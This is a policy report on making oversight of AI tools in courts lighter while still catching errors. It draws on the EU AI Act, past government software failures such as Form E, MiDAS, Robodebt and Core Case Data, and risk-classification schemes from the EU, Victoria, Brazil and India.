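# Lighter oversight of AI in courts that still catches errors

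## What courts use AI for and how paper-heavy oversight works

Courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe hearings, translate documents, summarise case files, search case law, sort incoming cases and help draft decisions. The legal definition of an AI system is broad. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Many of the newer court tools run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word and can therefore write fluent answers and drafts on request. AI tools that produce new text, images or sound are called generative AI.

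All of these tools make mistakes, but most of the mistakes do little harm. A misspelt street name in a transcript, for example, rarely matters. The point of overseeing AI in a court is to catch *material errors*, which are mistakes in an AI output that could change the result of a case or a party's rights if nobody corrects them. Many of the present rules rely on *paper-heavy oversight*, which works mainly through documents people must write, sign and file, whether or not these find errors. Before a court starts using a tool, one person writes a risk assessment, another signs a declaration and a third files a registration. A lighter regime would drop some of this writing and put the effort into checking outputs. It could also let a bad tool run unnoticed, and how great that danger is depends a good deal on what the tool does.

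### Court uses and the errors that come with them

In *Automation as Delegation of Power*, Carnat cites documented cases from Colombia, Mexico, Peru and India in which judges put questions to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. They asked about the law on autism therapy coverage and bail, how to hold a hearing in virtual reality, and child support calculations. They had no specialised legal tool and no established rules for using one. Carnat also cites a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who had a more settled routine. The judge reached an initial decision, the LLM wrote reasons for it, and the judge then revised those reasons.

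The best overview of official tools is the *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) by the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ). CEPEJ is a body of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and it keeps a public register of court technology. The uses described below are real, but the errors are hypothetical.

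Bulgaria has a legal research tool that analyses case law and drafts judicial acts. The well-known weakness of LLMs in this kind of work is hallucination, which is output that is false or nonsensical but reads fluently and plausibly. Suppose a judge asks whether a tenant may withhold rent when the heating fails, and a tool cites a supreme court judgment, with a date and case number, that does not exist. Looking up the case number would expose the error within a minute, but people may not check because the citation looks exactly like a real one.

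A fact missing from a summary is harder to catch. Suppose a tool condenses a 400-page custody file to three pages and leaves out a doctor's letter about one parent's relapse. Every sentence in the summary is true, so checking those sentences won't reveal the omission. Only someone who goes back to the file can notice it.

A one-word error in a transcript can reverse the meaning of testimony. For example, a witness says "I did not see him sign" and the transcript reads "I did see him sign". The judge who heard the witness may remember what was said, but appeal judges have only the transcript. Translation carries a similar risk. CEPEJ warns that translation tools choose words by probability, without regard to meaning or truth, and considers qualified human translators essential where nuance matters.

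Other tools do calculations. CEPEJ's examples of decision support include systems that work out scales for sentencing and compensation, and the German project StruKI covers applications for legal aid and cost orders in mass proceedings. If the income limit for legal aid rises and a calculator still uses the old one, it will wrongly refuse everyone whose income falls between the two limits, in every court that uses it, until someone notices. This is a *systematic fault*, a defect in a tool that repeats the same kind of error across many cases. It can harm hundreds of applicants, while a clerk who misreads a table harms one, but a single repair stops the error everywhere.

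Finally, courts use AI to sort documents. In Spain, the LexNET platform scans documents that lawyers submit, extracts names and other details, and fills in the form fields that route each document to the right place. If a tool like this misclassified an urgent request for a protection order as an ordinary family claim, a judge might not open it until three weeks later. All the harm would come from the delay, because no document in the case would contain a false sentence.

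Most of these outputs go through a person before they reach the parties, and CEPEJ has had no reports of fully automated decision-making without human supervision. Nearly every regime therefore relies on the *judge's review*, meaning the check of an AI output by the judge or court officer who will use it. Its weakness is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Carnat argues that chatbots make this worse because people assume that a system that converses well is expert and trustworthy, and then trust legal text that sounds authoritative but is wrong.

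### How many tools, and how little anyone knows about their effects

In June 2026 CEPEJ counted 176 tools in its register, 51 of them added in 2025. It classed 33 of those 51 as decision support, 25 as information and assistance services (such as public chatbots), 14 as sorting and workflow automation, 11 as anonymisation, 9 as document search, 5 as recording, transcription and translation, 3 as online dispute resolution and 2 as outcome prediction. The figures add up to 102 because many tools belong to two categories.

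These totals are only a rough measure of AI use in courts. The register covers "cyberjustice" tools, which include ordinary digitalisation, and CEPEJ notes that the shift towards generative AI came with the newer entries. Some countries report the parts of one large system separately, which inflates their numbers. Neither the register nor rules for approved tools cover what CEPEJ calls shadow AI, the unauthorised use of commercial chatbots by people who work in courts.

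According to CEPEJ, countries have not yet set up systematic ways to collect and analyse data on the effects of AI tools in courts. AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but CEPEJ knows of no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. A court administration that wants to lighten its rules therefore usually has no baseline error rate, and could not show afterwards that errors had stayed level. Defenders of heavy rules likewise cannot show that the paperwork reduces errors.

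### The EU AI Act as an example

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a good example of documentary oversight because it specifies the required documents. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include most tools meant to help a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act splits these duties between the *provider*, which supplies an AI system it has developed or had developed, and the *deployer*, which uses the system. In courts, the deployer is usually a court administration.

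A court can be both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. Springlex's *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems* defines a provider to include a public authority that puts a system into service under its own name. A ministry of justice that builds its own transcription tool therefore takes on the provider's duties as well. This will be common, since CEPEJ found that public bodies take the lead on court tools, with companies and universities supporting them.

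Article 16 contains the provider's duties, and Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* and *Article 16 obligations of providers of high risk AI systems* reproduce most of it. Together with the articles it refers to, it obliges a provider to:

- meet the Act's technical requirements, among them risk management, data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and a design that lets people oversee the system;
- write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and keep it;
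- run a quality management system;
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, where the provider controls them;
- put the system through a conformity assessment (a check against the requirements before release), draw up an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system;
- take corrective action when something is wrong, and prove conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request.

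A court that merely uses a tool has a shorter list. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official online text of that provision, the court must:

- use the tool according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the tool, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, and report risks and serious incidents to the provider and to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act;
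- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- comply with the registration rules, and refuse to use a system that is missing from the EU database;
- inform staff who will be subject to the tool at work, and inform people when a high-risk tool makes or assists decisions about them.

The court's largest piece of writing is the *impact assessment* under Article 27, a written analysis of how a tool could harm people's rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists its six parts: the process in which the court will use the tool, the period and frequency of use, the groups of people likely to be affected, the specific harms they risk, the human oversight, and what the court will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The court completes the assessment before first using the tool, can rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, updates the text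 when something changes, and sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form.

None of the duties on these lists binds a court yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the date for high-risk uses such as the administration of justice from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers delayed the date because technical standards and national authorities were running late and compliance was more burdensome than expected. How much of that burden to remove permanently is a separate dispute. Systems already in service before the new date have more time. If they are intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before then.

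The same law made some of the paperwork easier. A court that has already assessed a tool under data protection law may now refer to that assessment or copy parts of it, and the EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire with room for such references. The law also relaxed the AI literacy duty that has applied since February 2025. Courts must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

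### Following a procedure and finding an error

Even if the court had met every duty above, the transcript for the witness who did not see him sign would still be wrong. The court's impact assessment would list transcription errors among the risks and name the clerk who oversees the tool. The clerk would have a training certificate, and the log would show that the tool received a 52-minute recording at 11:14 and returned a transcript. An inspector would find nothing missing from these papers, but the error would remain until somebody played the recording.

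The paperwork shows that people followed a procedure. To find an error, someone has to compare the AI's output with an independent source, such as the recording, the full case file, the law report or the statute with this year's income limit. Oversight rules can require many documents without requiring that comparison.

Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits and override its output. Outsiders can see only whether a court assigned someone and trained them, and Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls such procedure "a poor proxy" for the ability itself. Bauer runs a compliance firm, and the paper is a theoretical model of liability, so this is an argument rather than a finding. The paper's only evidence on this point is a randomised study of 40 clinicians who used AI to read scans for torn knee ligaments, in which automation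 bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help. That percentage shouldn't be applied to judges, but the study does show that trained professionals with full power to overrule a machine may fail to do so.

The Act also lets providers use procedure as proof of compliance. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that a provider that follows the official European standards gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume that the system meets the requirements those standards cover unless someone shows otherwise, but a tool with this presumption can still transcribe a witness's words incorrectly.

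The Act requires more than paperwork. The duties listed above include monitoring, suspension and corrective action, and a court that took them seriously would find errors. But Article 26 sets no number of outputs to check, no frequency and no standard to check them against. One court might compare a hundred transcripts a month with the recordings while another waits for complaints, and both could call this monitoring. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight, which leaves some legal room for a lighter regime.

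Documents can help in ways that checking cannot. To write an impact assessment, someone has to think about who could get hurt before the tool handles its first case. And if a clerk spots the outdated income limit, corrects one refusal by hand and tells nobody, the fault remains for the next applicant. An *audit log*, which automatically records what the tool received, what it produced and what the user did with it, would let the court trace the other refusals.

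### The four jobs of oversight

It helps to separate what oversight is for. It has four jobs, and the legal-aid calculator can illustrate them all.

The first job is to prevent errors from reaching a case. Before release, someone runs the calculator on old applications with known answers, including a few just above and just below the income limit. A court system with many tools cannot test them all equally thoroughly, so it may sort AI uses into *risk tiers*, classes in which every use receives the same level of checking. It may also give the testing to a *central technical unit*, a body serving many courts that tests, approves, monitors and can suspend AI tools. Most of the documents the AI Act requires serve this job, since people write them before the tool is used on a case.

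Detection means noticing the errors that got through. The judge's review may catch a single wrong refusal, but a *sample audit* is more likely to reveal a pattern of them. A sample audit is an independent check of a random selection of AI-assisted cases, used to estimate a tool's error rate.

To correct an error, the court has to fix the applicant's case, find the others who received the same wrong refusal, and suspend the calculator if it is still making the error. To learn from the error, someone then updates the income limit, adds a test that would have caught the old one, and warns the other courts that use the tool.

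*Meaningful control* is oversight that finds and corrects material errors, run by people with the power to reject an output or stop a tool. Prevention reduces the number of errors left to find, and learning keeps old ones from recurring, but a court that doesn't also look for errors can't know whether its prevention works. A judge with four minutes for each draft decision can legally reject it but will seldom find the reason to. An auditor who finds forty wrong refusals but can only mention them in an annual report can't get them corrected. The amount of paperwork doesn't show whether control is meaningful. Better evidence would be how many material errors people found, how many they corrected, and how long a faulty tool kept running before somebody stopped it.

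## What has gone wrong when systems ran with little scrutiny

Court AI is too new to have a long record of failures, and the best-documented breakdowns come from ordinary software. Public records are detailed enough to reconstruct four of them. Two were in the courts of England and Wales, where a divorce form added up people's money wrongly and a case-management system hid documents from judges. The other two were in Michigan and Australia, where benefit agencies used averaged incomes to accuse people of fraud or of owing money. In at least two of the four cases, people noticed the error years before anyone stopped it.

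### A wrong total in a divorce form

Couples who divorce in England and Wales set out their finances on a document called Form E. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, put a version online with a calculator for each person's net assets. In some versions the calculator skipped certain debts, which made people look richer than they were. For example, a husband with £300,000 in assets and £80,000 in skipped debts would have appeared to be worth £300,000, and his wife's lawyer might have asked for half of that.

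Nicola Matheson-Durrant, a family law expert, spotted the fault in December 2015, after it had been online for 20 months, according to Engadget's *Software error overinflates thousands of UK divorce settlements* (2015). *Family Justice*, the minister's statement to Parliament (Vara, 2016), gives the rest of the timeline. The ministry heard of the fault on 10 December and had a corrected form online four days later, but officials did not immediately see what the fault meant for cases already filed. Vara found out on 16 December and ordered an investigation, which found that the same faulty formula had also been online from April 2011 to January 2012. A later version of the form removed it, apparently without anyone realising that this fixed an error, and the formula returned in 2014.

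HMCTS staff checked 36,527 cases with a Form E from the two periods and found a wrong total in 3,638, about 10%. Of these, 1,403 were still open, so HMCTS could warn the courts. It wrote to the parties in the 2,235 closed cases, who could apply without a fee to change or set aside the order. Gove, the justice secretary, later reported in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* that a related form, E1, had the same fault. A search of 459 cases found three wrong totals.

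Vara described no test of the formula before release. The safeguard was the litigation itself, in which two opposing parties and a judge all had reason to look at the figures. Vara pointed out, fairly, that a wrong total may not have led to a wrong settlement, because parties often dispute or replace these early figures later. Some people probably corrected their own totals, but if so, nobody put those corrections together and traced them to the form. Vara gave no figure for how many settlements the error changed.

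A single test with an invented couple whose debts were known would have exposed the error in the formula before release. After release, a clerk who redid the sums in 30 of these files, chosen at random, would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong total.

### Averaged incomes in Michigan and Australia

The two benefit agencies made the same arithmetic mistake. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, loses her job, and claims unemployment benefit for the second half. Her employer reports only the total for the quarter. An agency that spreads the $6,500 evenly over 13 weeks will conclude that she earned $500 every week, and she will appear to have committed fraud even though she truthfully reported no earnings for the weeks she was out of work.

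In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began automating fraud findings with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to Bridge Michigan, the state had the system designed to operate without human oversight, and it flagged 40,000 people who had made valid claims. Many had to pay money back. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

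The agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It reviewed more than 20,000 of them the following year and found that 93% were wrong, Associated Press (2017) reported. At that rate, someone who checked just three findings before the letters went out would have had about a 1-in-3,000 chance of finding all three correct.

A second group of roughly 28,000 cases is more instructive for courts. The computer had identified the suspected fraud, but staff had played some part in the decision. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the figures. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on averaged quarterly wages. The gap between 93% and 47.5% does not measure what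 the staff contributed, because the two groups may have differed from the start and "some level of staff involvement" could mean almost anything. Still, nearly half of the reviewed findings were wrong even though a person had handled each case.

Michigan had formal oversight, but problems persisted. By the Associated Press's count, an audit released in January 2017 was at least the fifth since 2011 to criticise the agency, though part of its criticism concerned other matters, such as collecting from employers who owed money. State auditors had also found in April 2016 that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. This was a serious gap because the accused were the most likely to spot a false accusation, but they could hardly correct a mistake that nobody had explained to them. FOX 17's reporters had by then spent a year on such stories. Michigan Public (2016)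 reported that even after the 93% figure came out, a member of Congress had to call for a review of the remaining automatic cases. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and in 2022 spent US$20 million to settle a class action.

Australia's Department of Human Services used averaging on a much larger scale. Its scheme, later known as Robodebt, started in 2015 and looked for overpayments back to the 2010–11 financial year. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private collection agencies. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued by the government that later set up the inquiry, gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims.

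People noticed this error early. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Oversight agencies held several inquiries, and the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly ruled against income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the method stayed in use for everyone else. The scheme also relied on recipients to answer letters about their income, which some could not do because of disability, disadvantage or distress.

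In November 2019 the Australian government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and late that year the Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

Neither system used AI, yet both went wrong. Robodebt's software did what its owners wanted, so testers who compared the program with its specification would have passed it, even though the rule the owners had chosen was faulty.

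### Hidden documents in the English courts

HMCTS keeps files for civil, family and tribunal cases in Core Case Data, an ordinary database system. When several people acted on the same case at the same moment, for instance by uploading documents, a fault hid some documents and data fields, according to HMCTS's *Annual Report 2026* (2026). A judge in a disability benefit appeal could open the file, find no medical records, and have no way to tell that anyone had submitted them. An AI summary that leaves out a doctor's letter has much the same effect.

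HMCTS introduced the software in 2018. From 2019, senior technical staff warned about lost data, according to an internal report described in the BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing*. But the courts minister told Parliament that HMCTS identified the problem in 2023 and applied the final fix in January 2025 (Sackman, 2025, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*).

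A March 2024 briefing for the chief executive of HMCTS shows that officials first rated the risk as high and thought the fault was very likely to affect case outcomes. A team then looked at a subset of the most recent three months of cases from the Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, although the fault had probably existed for years. The team identified 609 cases with possible problems, examined 109 of them and found one with a potentially significant impact. Managers then judged the overall risk to be low and ended the checks.

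The briefing offered the reassurance that court staff would spot anomalies and correct them by hand. But management had decided not to tell judges and lawyers that documents might be missing, because it thought telling them would probably do more harm than good. HMCTS therefore relied on people in the courtroom to notice missing documents without any warning.

The matter was reopened only after a whistleblower raised concerns. A senior IT professional from the Prison Service led a second investigation, which concluded in November 2024 that HMCTS still did not know the extent of the damage. The BBC made the matter public in August 2025.

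HMCTS had once reacted very differently to a warning. In January 2016 Gove learned that staff had mishandled one arrest warrant for someone who had missed a court hearing over a breached community sentence. HMCTS checked 725 live warrants of this type in Greater Manchester and found 51 more errors, then widened the check to 4,054 across England and Wales and found another 69. In Greater Manchester, individual staff had ignored the written procedures.

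After the BBC's story, HMCTS began to analyse all of the roughly 700,000 cases from the period of the Core Case Data fault. Sackman (2025) gave the first result that October in *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal*. A judge had confirmed that a missing document could have changed the outcome in one of 455 potentially affected cases. The Independent's *Hundreds of thousands of benefit cases to be checked for errors* (2025) applied that ratio to all 700,000 cases and arrived at around 1,500, which was a mistake because the 455 were already under suspicion. HMCTS has since put the affected share at 0.002%. Its annual report does not give the total number of cases behind that percentage, but 0.002% of 700,000 would be 14. HMCTS offered the parties involved the chance to have the decision set aside and the appeal heard again.

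So the damage was probably small, and much of the reason may be that lawyers and parties still prepared and checked documents themselves. HMCTS says, according to the Law Gazette, that the documents were available through other means, such as the parties' own bundles. *Court Service Cover Up* (2025), a post on the family law blog Pink Tape, describes how lawyers catch gaps by checking what the judge has in front of them. Someone who appeals a benefit decision without a lawyer has less protection. When managers called off the search in 2024, they had examined far too little to know that the damage was small.

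A random audit would almost certainly have missed this problem. If one case in 50,000 is affected, a random sample of 455 cases has less than a 1% chance of including an affected case. An automatic check comparing the number of documents received with the number visible would have been much more likely to catch it. HMCTS has now added monitoring and alerts.

Thorough testing before release might have caught the fault too, but HMCTS had a poor record of testing. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that HMCTS rolled out Common Platform, the criminal courts' separate case system, after only partly evaluating one early site and without completing robust technical tests. It also found that some offenders went without the electronic tags they should have worn because of IT problems. Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS reform programme is making progress but has put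 avoidable pressure* quotes these findings. By November 2022, 76% of criminal courts were using the system, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023).

In November 2025 a brief fault in the immigration tribunal's case system blocked applications for help with fees. The system then treated people entitled to a waiver as having failed to pay, and up to 95 appeals may have been wrongly struck out before HMCTS reinstated them.

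### What carries over to AI

Lawyers have caused the clearest AI failure in the English courts so far. Around fifty reported cases in England and Wales have involved fake citations, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives*. Formal checks existed here too, since solicitors were already responsible for the accuracy of work they delegated and a senior court had issued a clear warning.

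The Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber responded by requiring lawyers who apply for judicial review there to sign a statement that every authority they cite exists, can be found from its citation, and supports the point it is cited for. A signature proves little by itself, but unlike most compliance forms, this statement requires the lawyer to look something up, anyone can check it within minutes, and a lawyer who signs falsely should expect a referral to the regulator.

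The older failures are only a partial guide to such tools. A calculator makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input, so one good test exposes it, and a search for the bad formula finds the people it harmed. An LLM can cite correctly throughout a test and later invent a judgment. Testing before release therefore proves less for an LLM than it would have for Form E, and oversight has to rely more on checking live outputs.

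In another way, the benefit cases probably overstate the risk in a court. MiDAS issued fraud findings without human review, whereas a court tool usually produces a draft or transcript that somebody reads. That reading offers some protection, but given automation bias, the 47.5% reversal rate in Michigan is a reason not to count on it.

The managers' conduct is the part of these cases that applies best to AI. Officials in Australia and at HMCTS received warnings from people who understood the problem, but carried on. Their decisions did not depend on the type of software, and there is little reason to think that a manager who ignores a warning about a database would act on one about a language model.

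### How long the errors lasted

The fault in the 2011 Form E was discovered only because the fault in its successor was, and without one attentive specialist both might have gone unnoticed. BBC sources also describe a separate fault that removed more than 4,000 documents from hundreds of family cases, including child protection cases. The BBC understands that nobody investigated whether this fault changed any outcomes.

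A collection like this cannot provide an error rate for court software, let alone for court AI. It also cannot show that lightly supervised systems fail more often than others, because systems that work do not prompt inquiries. It over-represents errors that are easy to prove, such as fake citations, and under-represents omissions.

Subject to that caution, people took between one and three years to notice most of these faults, and the time from the first warning to the repair ranged from four days to about six years. Earlier detection would have been enough to limit the harm from Form E, but it would have done little about Robodebt, because ministers ignored the warnings. The checks in the last column would probably have revealed each error, but somebody would still have needed the power and the will to stop the system.

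| Failure | Time before someone noticed | Time from then until it stopped | Check that would probably have caught it earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form E calculator | 20 months for the second faulty version; nobody reported the first while it was online | 4 days | A test of every new version on invented finances with a known total |
| MiDAS | Unclear; press reports by about 2015 | Unclear; automatic findings ran for 22 months in all | Comparing a few fraud findings with week-by-week wages before sending any letters |
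| Robodebt | Under two years; heavy criticism by the end of 2016 | About three years | A legal review of averaging, and a trial on people whose payslips were available |
| Core Case Data | About a year by the leaked report; about three years by the official account | Five to six years by the leaked report; up to two by the official account | An automatic comparison of documents received with documents visible |
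| Lawyers' false citations | Varies by case | Still occurring | Looking up every citation before filing |

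## Sorting court uses of AI by risk

Every check that would have exposed those failures takes staff time, and risk tiers are a way to ration it. If a court sorts its uses well, its staff can stop writing assessments of the program that books courtrooms and spend those hours comparing transcripts with recordings. But a harmful tool wrongly labeled "low risk" goes unchecked, and the label gives everyone a reason not to check it later.

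The court has to sort uses of AI rather than AI products, because the same language model can fix the commas in a finished judgment and propose a sum for damages.

### What puts a use in a higher tier

The first step in sorting uses of AI by risk is to identify what each output affects. A summary that a judge reads before a hearing informs the judgment, while a plain-language summary written for the press after the judgment does not. Even a program that does what looks like bookkeeping, such as checking whether someone has paid a court fee, can determine whether an appeal goes ahead, as the immigration appeals wrongly struck out in November 2025 showed.

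Risk also depends on how much harm an error would do and whether the court could undo it. A wrong refusal of legal aid is serious, but the court can reverse it and pay the lawyer later, unless the applicant has already gone through the hearing without one. The court can't give back four extra days in custody or restore the anonymity of a child whose name was left in a published judgment.

Risk also depends on whether someone later in the case would notice an error. That person needs an independent source to check the output against, a reason to check it, and enough time to do so before the harm happens. An opposing lawyer has all three when a draft cites a judgment that doesn't exist. A man without a lawyer, whose medical letter is missing from an AI summary, has the letter at home but may never see the summary.

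The last factor is the number of cases. If a tool handles *n* cases a year, makes a material error in a share *p* of them, and somebody notices a share *d* of those errors in time, then *n* × *p* × (1 − *d*) errors a year get through. For example, if a drafting assistant handles 400 cases a year and gets 5% of them materially wrong, and judges catch half of the errors, ten get through. If a program that schedules hearings handles 20,000 cases and gets 0.5% of them materially wrong, and people notice a fifth of the errors, 80 get through. These figures are invented, but they show why a routine tool can deserve more attention than one that seems riskier.

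The formula deliberately leaves out severity because harms as different as a late letter and a week in prison can't sensibly be measured on one scale. It seems better to set a use's minimum tier by its worst plausible error, then raise the tier if volume is high or errors are unlikely to be detected.

### Fixed lists and risk matrices

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation*, written for the courts of the Australian state of Victoria, compares two ways to sort AI uses by risk. A fixed list assigns each use a category, so facial recognition, for example, is always high risk. Lists are simple and certain, but they leave no discretion and go out of date quickly. With a matrix, an assessor rates how likely each risk is and how bad the consequences would be, and these two ratings together determine the risk level. A matrix adapts better to new technology and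 leaves the decision with the court, but it is more complex, and two assessors may interpret it differently.

The Victorian commission chose the matrix, recommending a court version of a framework that the state government began piloting in 2025. An official works through a set of questions and, for every "yes", rates consequence and likelihood. Any remaining risk of medium or higher leads to a more detailed assessment and consultation with the people the tool would affect. The commission also thought a framework without prohibitions was less likely to interfere with judicial independence.

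The weakest part of the risk rating is the estimate of likelihood, which is a guess, often by someone who wants the tool. Nobody knows before release how often a tool will err in that court, and few courts measure its errors afterwards. The commission's example questions cover bias, human rights, judicial independence, privacy and cost, but none directly addresses whether anyone would notice a wrong output or how many cases it would affect. Each "yes" answer also creates more paperwork. Representatives of Victoria's main tribunal told the commission that the framework had the right questions but that nobody had yet tested it in any detail.

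The objection that lists go out of date applies most strongly to lists of technologies. An entry for "facial recognition" may need revising every year, but one for "anything that affects whether a person stays in custody" will not. A lighter regime would probably do better to start with a short list of default tiers based on what the output affects. Anyone could then move a use to a higher tier by pointing to one of the factors above. Moving it to a lower tier would require measured evidence and the agreement of someone outside the court that wants the tool.

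### The EU sorts by intended purpose

Annex III of the AI Act is a fixed list. Its entry for courts, point 8(a), covers tools meant to help a judge work out the facts and the law of a case or apply one to the other. Article 6(3) then lets some listed systems out of the high-risk class. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* (2026) gives the four grounds. The system must:

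- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment; or
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. An exception removes most of the paperwork, but according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a provider that relies on one must still document its reasoning and enter the system in the EU database.

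The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. It extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that even the final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still treat the guidelines as a benchmark.

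The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, on the Commission's help site, gives examples of which court uses of AI are high-risk. A system that drafts the reasoning or the decision is high-risk, even for small claims and undisputed payment orders, and so is one that analyses the facts of a case and picks the precedents that fit. A search engine that finds judgments by keyword or area of law is not high-risk. A program that sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance, qualifies for an exception unless it also recommends whether a claim is admissible.

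The most useful example is a system for repetitive cases, such as hundreds of near-identical claims. It extracts the facts from each claim and groups similar ones, searches earlier decisions for patterns of reasoning, and suggests text for the new decision based on how similar cases ended. A program that did only the extraction and grouping could count as preparatory and avoid the high-risk classification. The Commission classes the whole system as high-risk because the combined output may influence the decision. A supplier therefore can't avoid the duties by selling the system as three separate modules. Promising that a judge will read everything doesn't remove the duties either. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that human involvement doesn't affect the classification, because oversight is one of the duties that follow from it.

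These rules guard well against evasion, but they classify a system by its purpose, and harm doesn't always follow purpose. Hearing transcription falls outside point 8(a), although the Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. A tool that builds a chronology from the evidence also falls outside it, on the ground that it only organises the material. If that chronology omits the doctor's letter, the judge is as badly off as with an incomplete summary. The Commission even lists checking the payment of court fees among purely ancillary tasks. The EU classes determine which legal duties apply, and a court that also used them to decide what to check would miss some of its most damaging errors.

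### Brazil lets courts classify their own tools

Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça), which oversees the country's courts, has a scheme written specifically for them. Its *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) has three categories.

It prohibits tools whose results people cannot review or change. It also bans tools that provide grounds for a decision by predicting crime or reoffending from people's personality or behaviour, tools that rank people by behaviour or social situation to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible, and tools that use biometrics to recognise emotions.

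High-risk uses include profiling people's behaviour, monitoring it with facial recognition, weighing evidence in contested cases, deciding whether facts amount to a crime, and deciding how the law applies to particular facts, such as when calculating damages.

Low-risk uses include transcription, summaries, sorting cases, finding precedents, anonymisation, and drafting text for a judge who supervises the work and decides on the final version.

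For a high-risk tool, the court must carry out a continuing impact assessment, publish its conclusions, and arrange regular audits and constant monitoring. It must also provide plain-language documentation and, where technically possible, automatic logs and representative test data. It must register the tool before development begins and update the entry with each important version. For a low-risk tool, the court only has to file a short registration before release and review the tool periodically to confirm that the risk is still low. In both categories, courts have 72 hours to report an adverse event to a national committee.

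The EU scheme classes a system that drafts small-claims decisions as high-risk however carefully the judge reads the draft, while the Brazilian scheme can class the same system as low-risk because the judge reads it. Brazil's approach is much easier for courts, but its reasoning is close to circular. The court puts the tool in the low-risk tier because it assumes that the judge's review works, and then drops the audits that would show whether it does. That assumption needs testing because automation bias can lead judges to accept a draft too readily.

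Brazil's list also counts preparatory work for a high-risk task as low-risk, and its annex has no rule for assessing linked modules together. A court could therefore register the parts of the repetitive-cases system separately as fact extraction, precedent search and supervised drafting, all of which count as low-risk.

### India's draft offers a fast route for administrative tools

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, published on 3 June 2026 for comment until 20 June, contain two shortcuts that a lighter regime might copy. Both depend on whether a tool's function is administrative or adjudicatory. A function is adjudicatory if it involves applying law to facts to determine someone's rights.

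One shortcut offers approval within thirty days to tools that serve only administrative purposes without using the parties' personal data, do not affect adjudication, and work much like an already approved tool. The draft otherwise requires a comprehensive technical and ethical impact assessment before approval, and it is unclear whether fast-tracked tools need one. The conditions are strict enough to keep most dangerous tools out. Similarity is the weakest condition, since the faulty Form E of 2014 was functionally similar to a predecessor that added up correctly.

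The other shortcut is verification by class. Normally, court officers must take reasonable care to verify an AI output before using it, unless they record reasons for skipping the check. For a purely administrative tool with "established reliability", a certificate from the court's AI office would replace the checks on individual outputs. For example, if a registry sends 300 notices a day and a clerk spends one minute checking each, the certificate would save five hours of checking a day.

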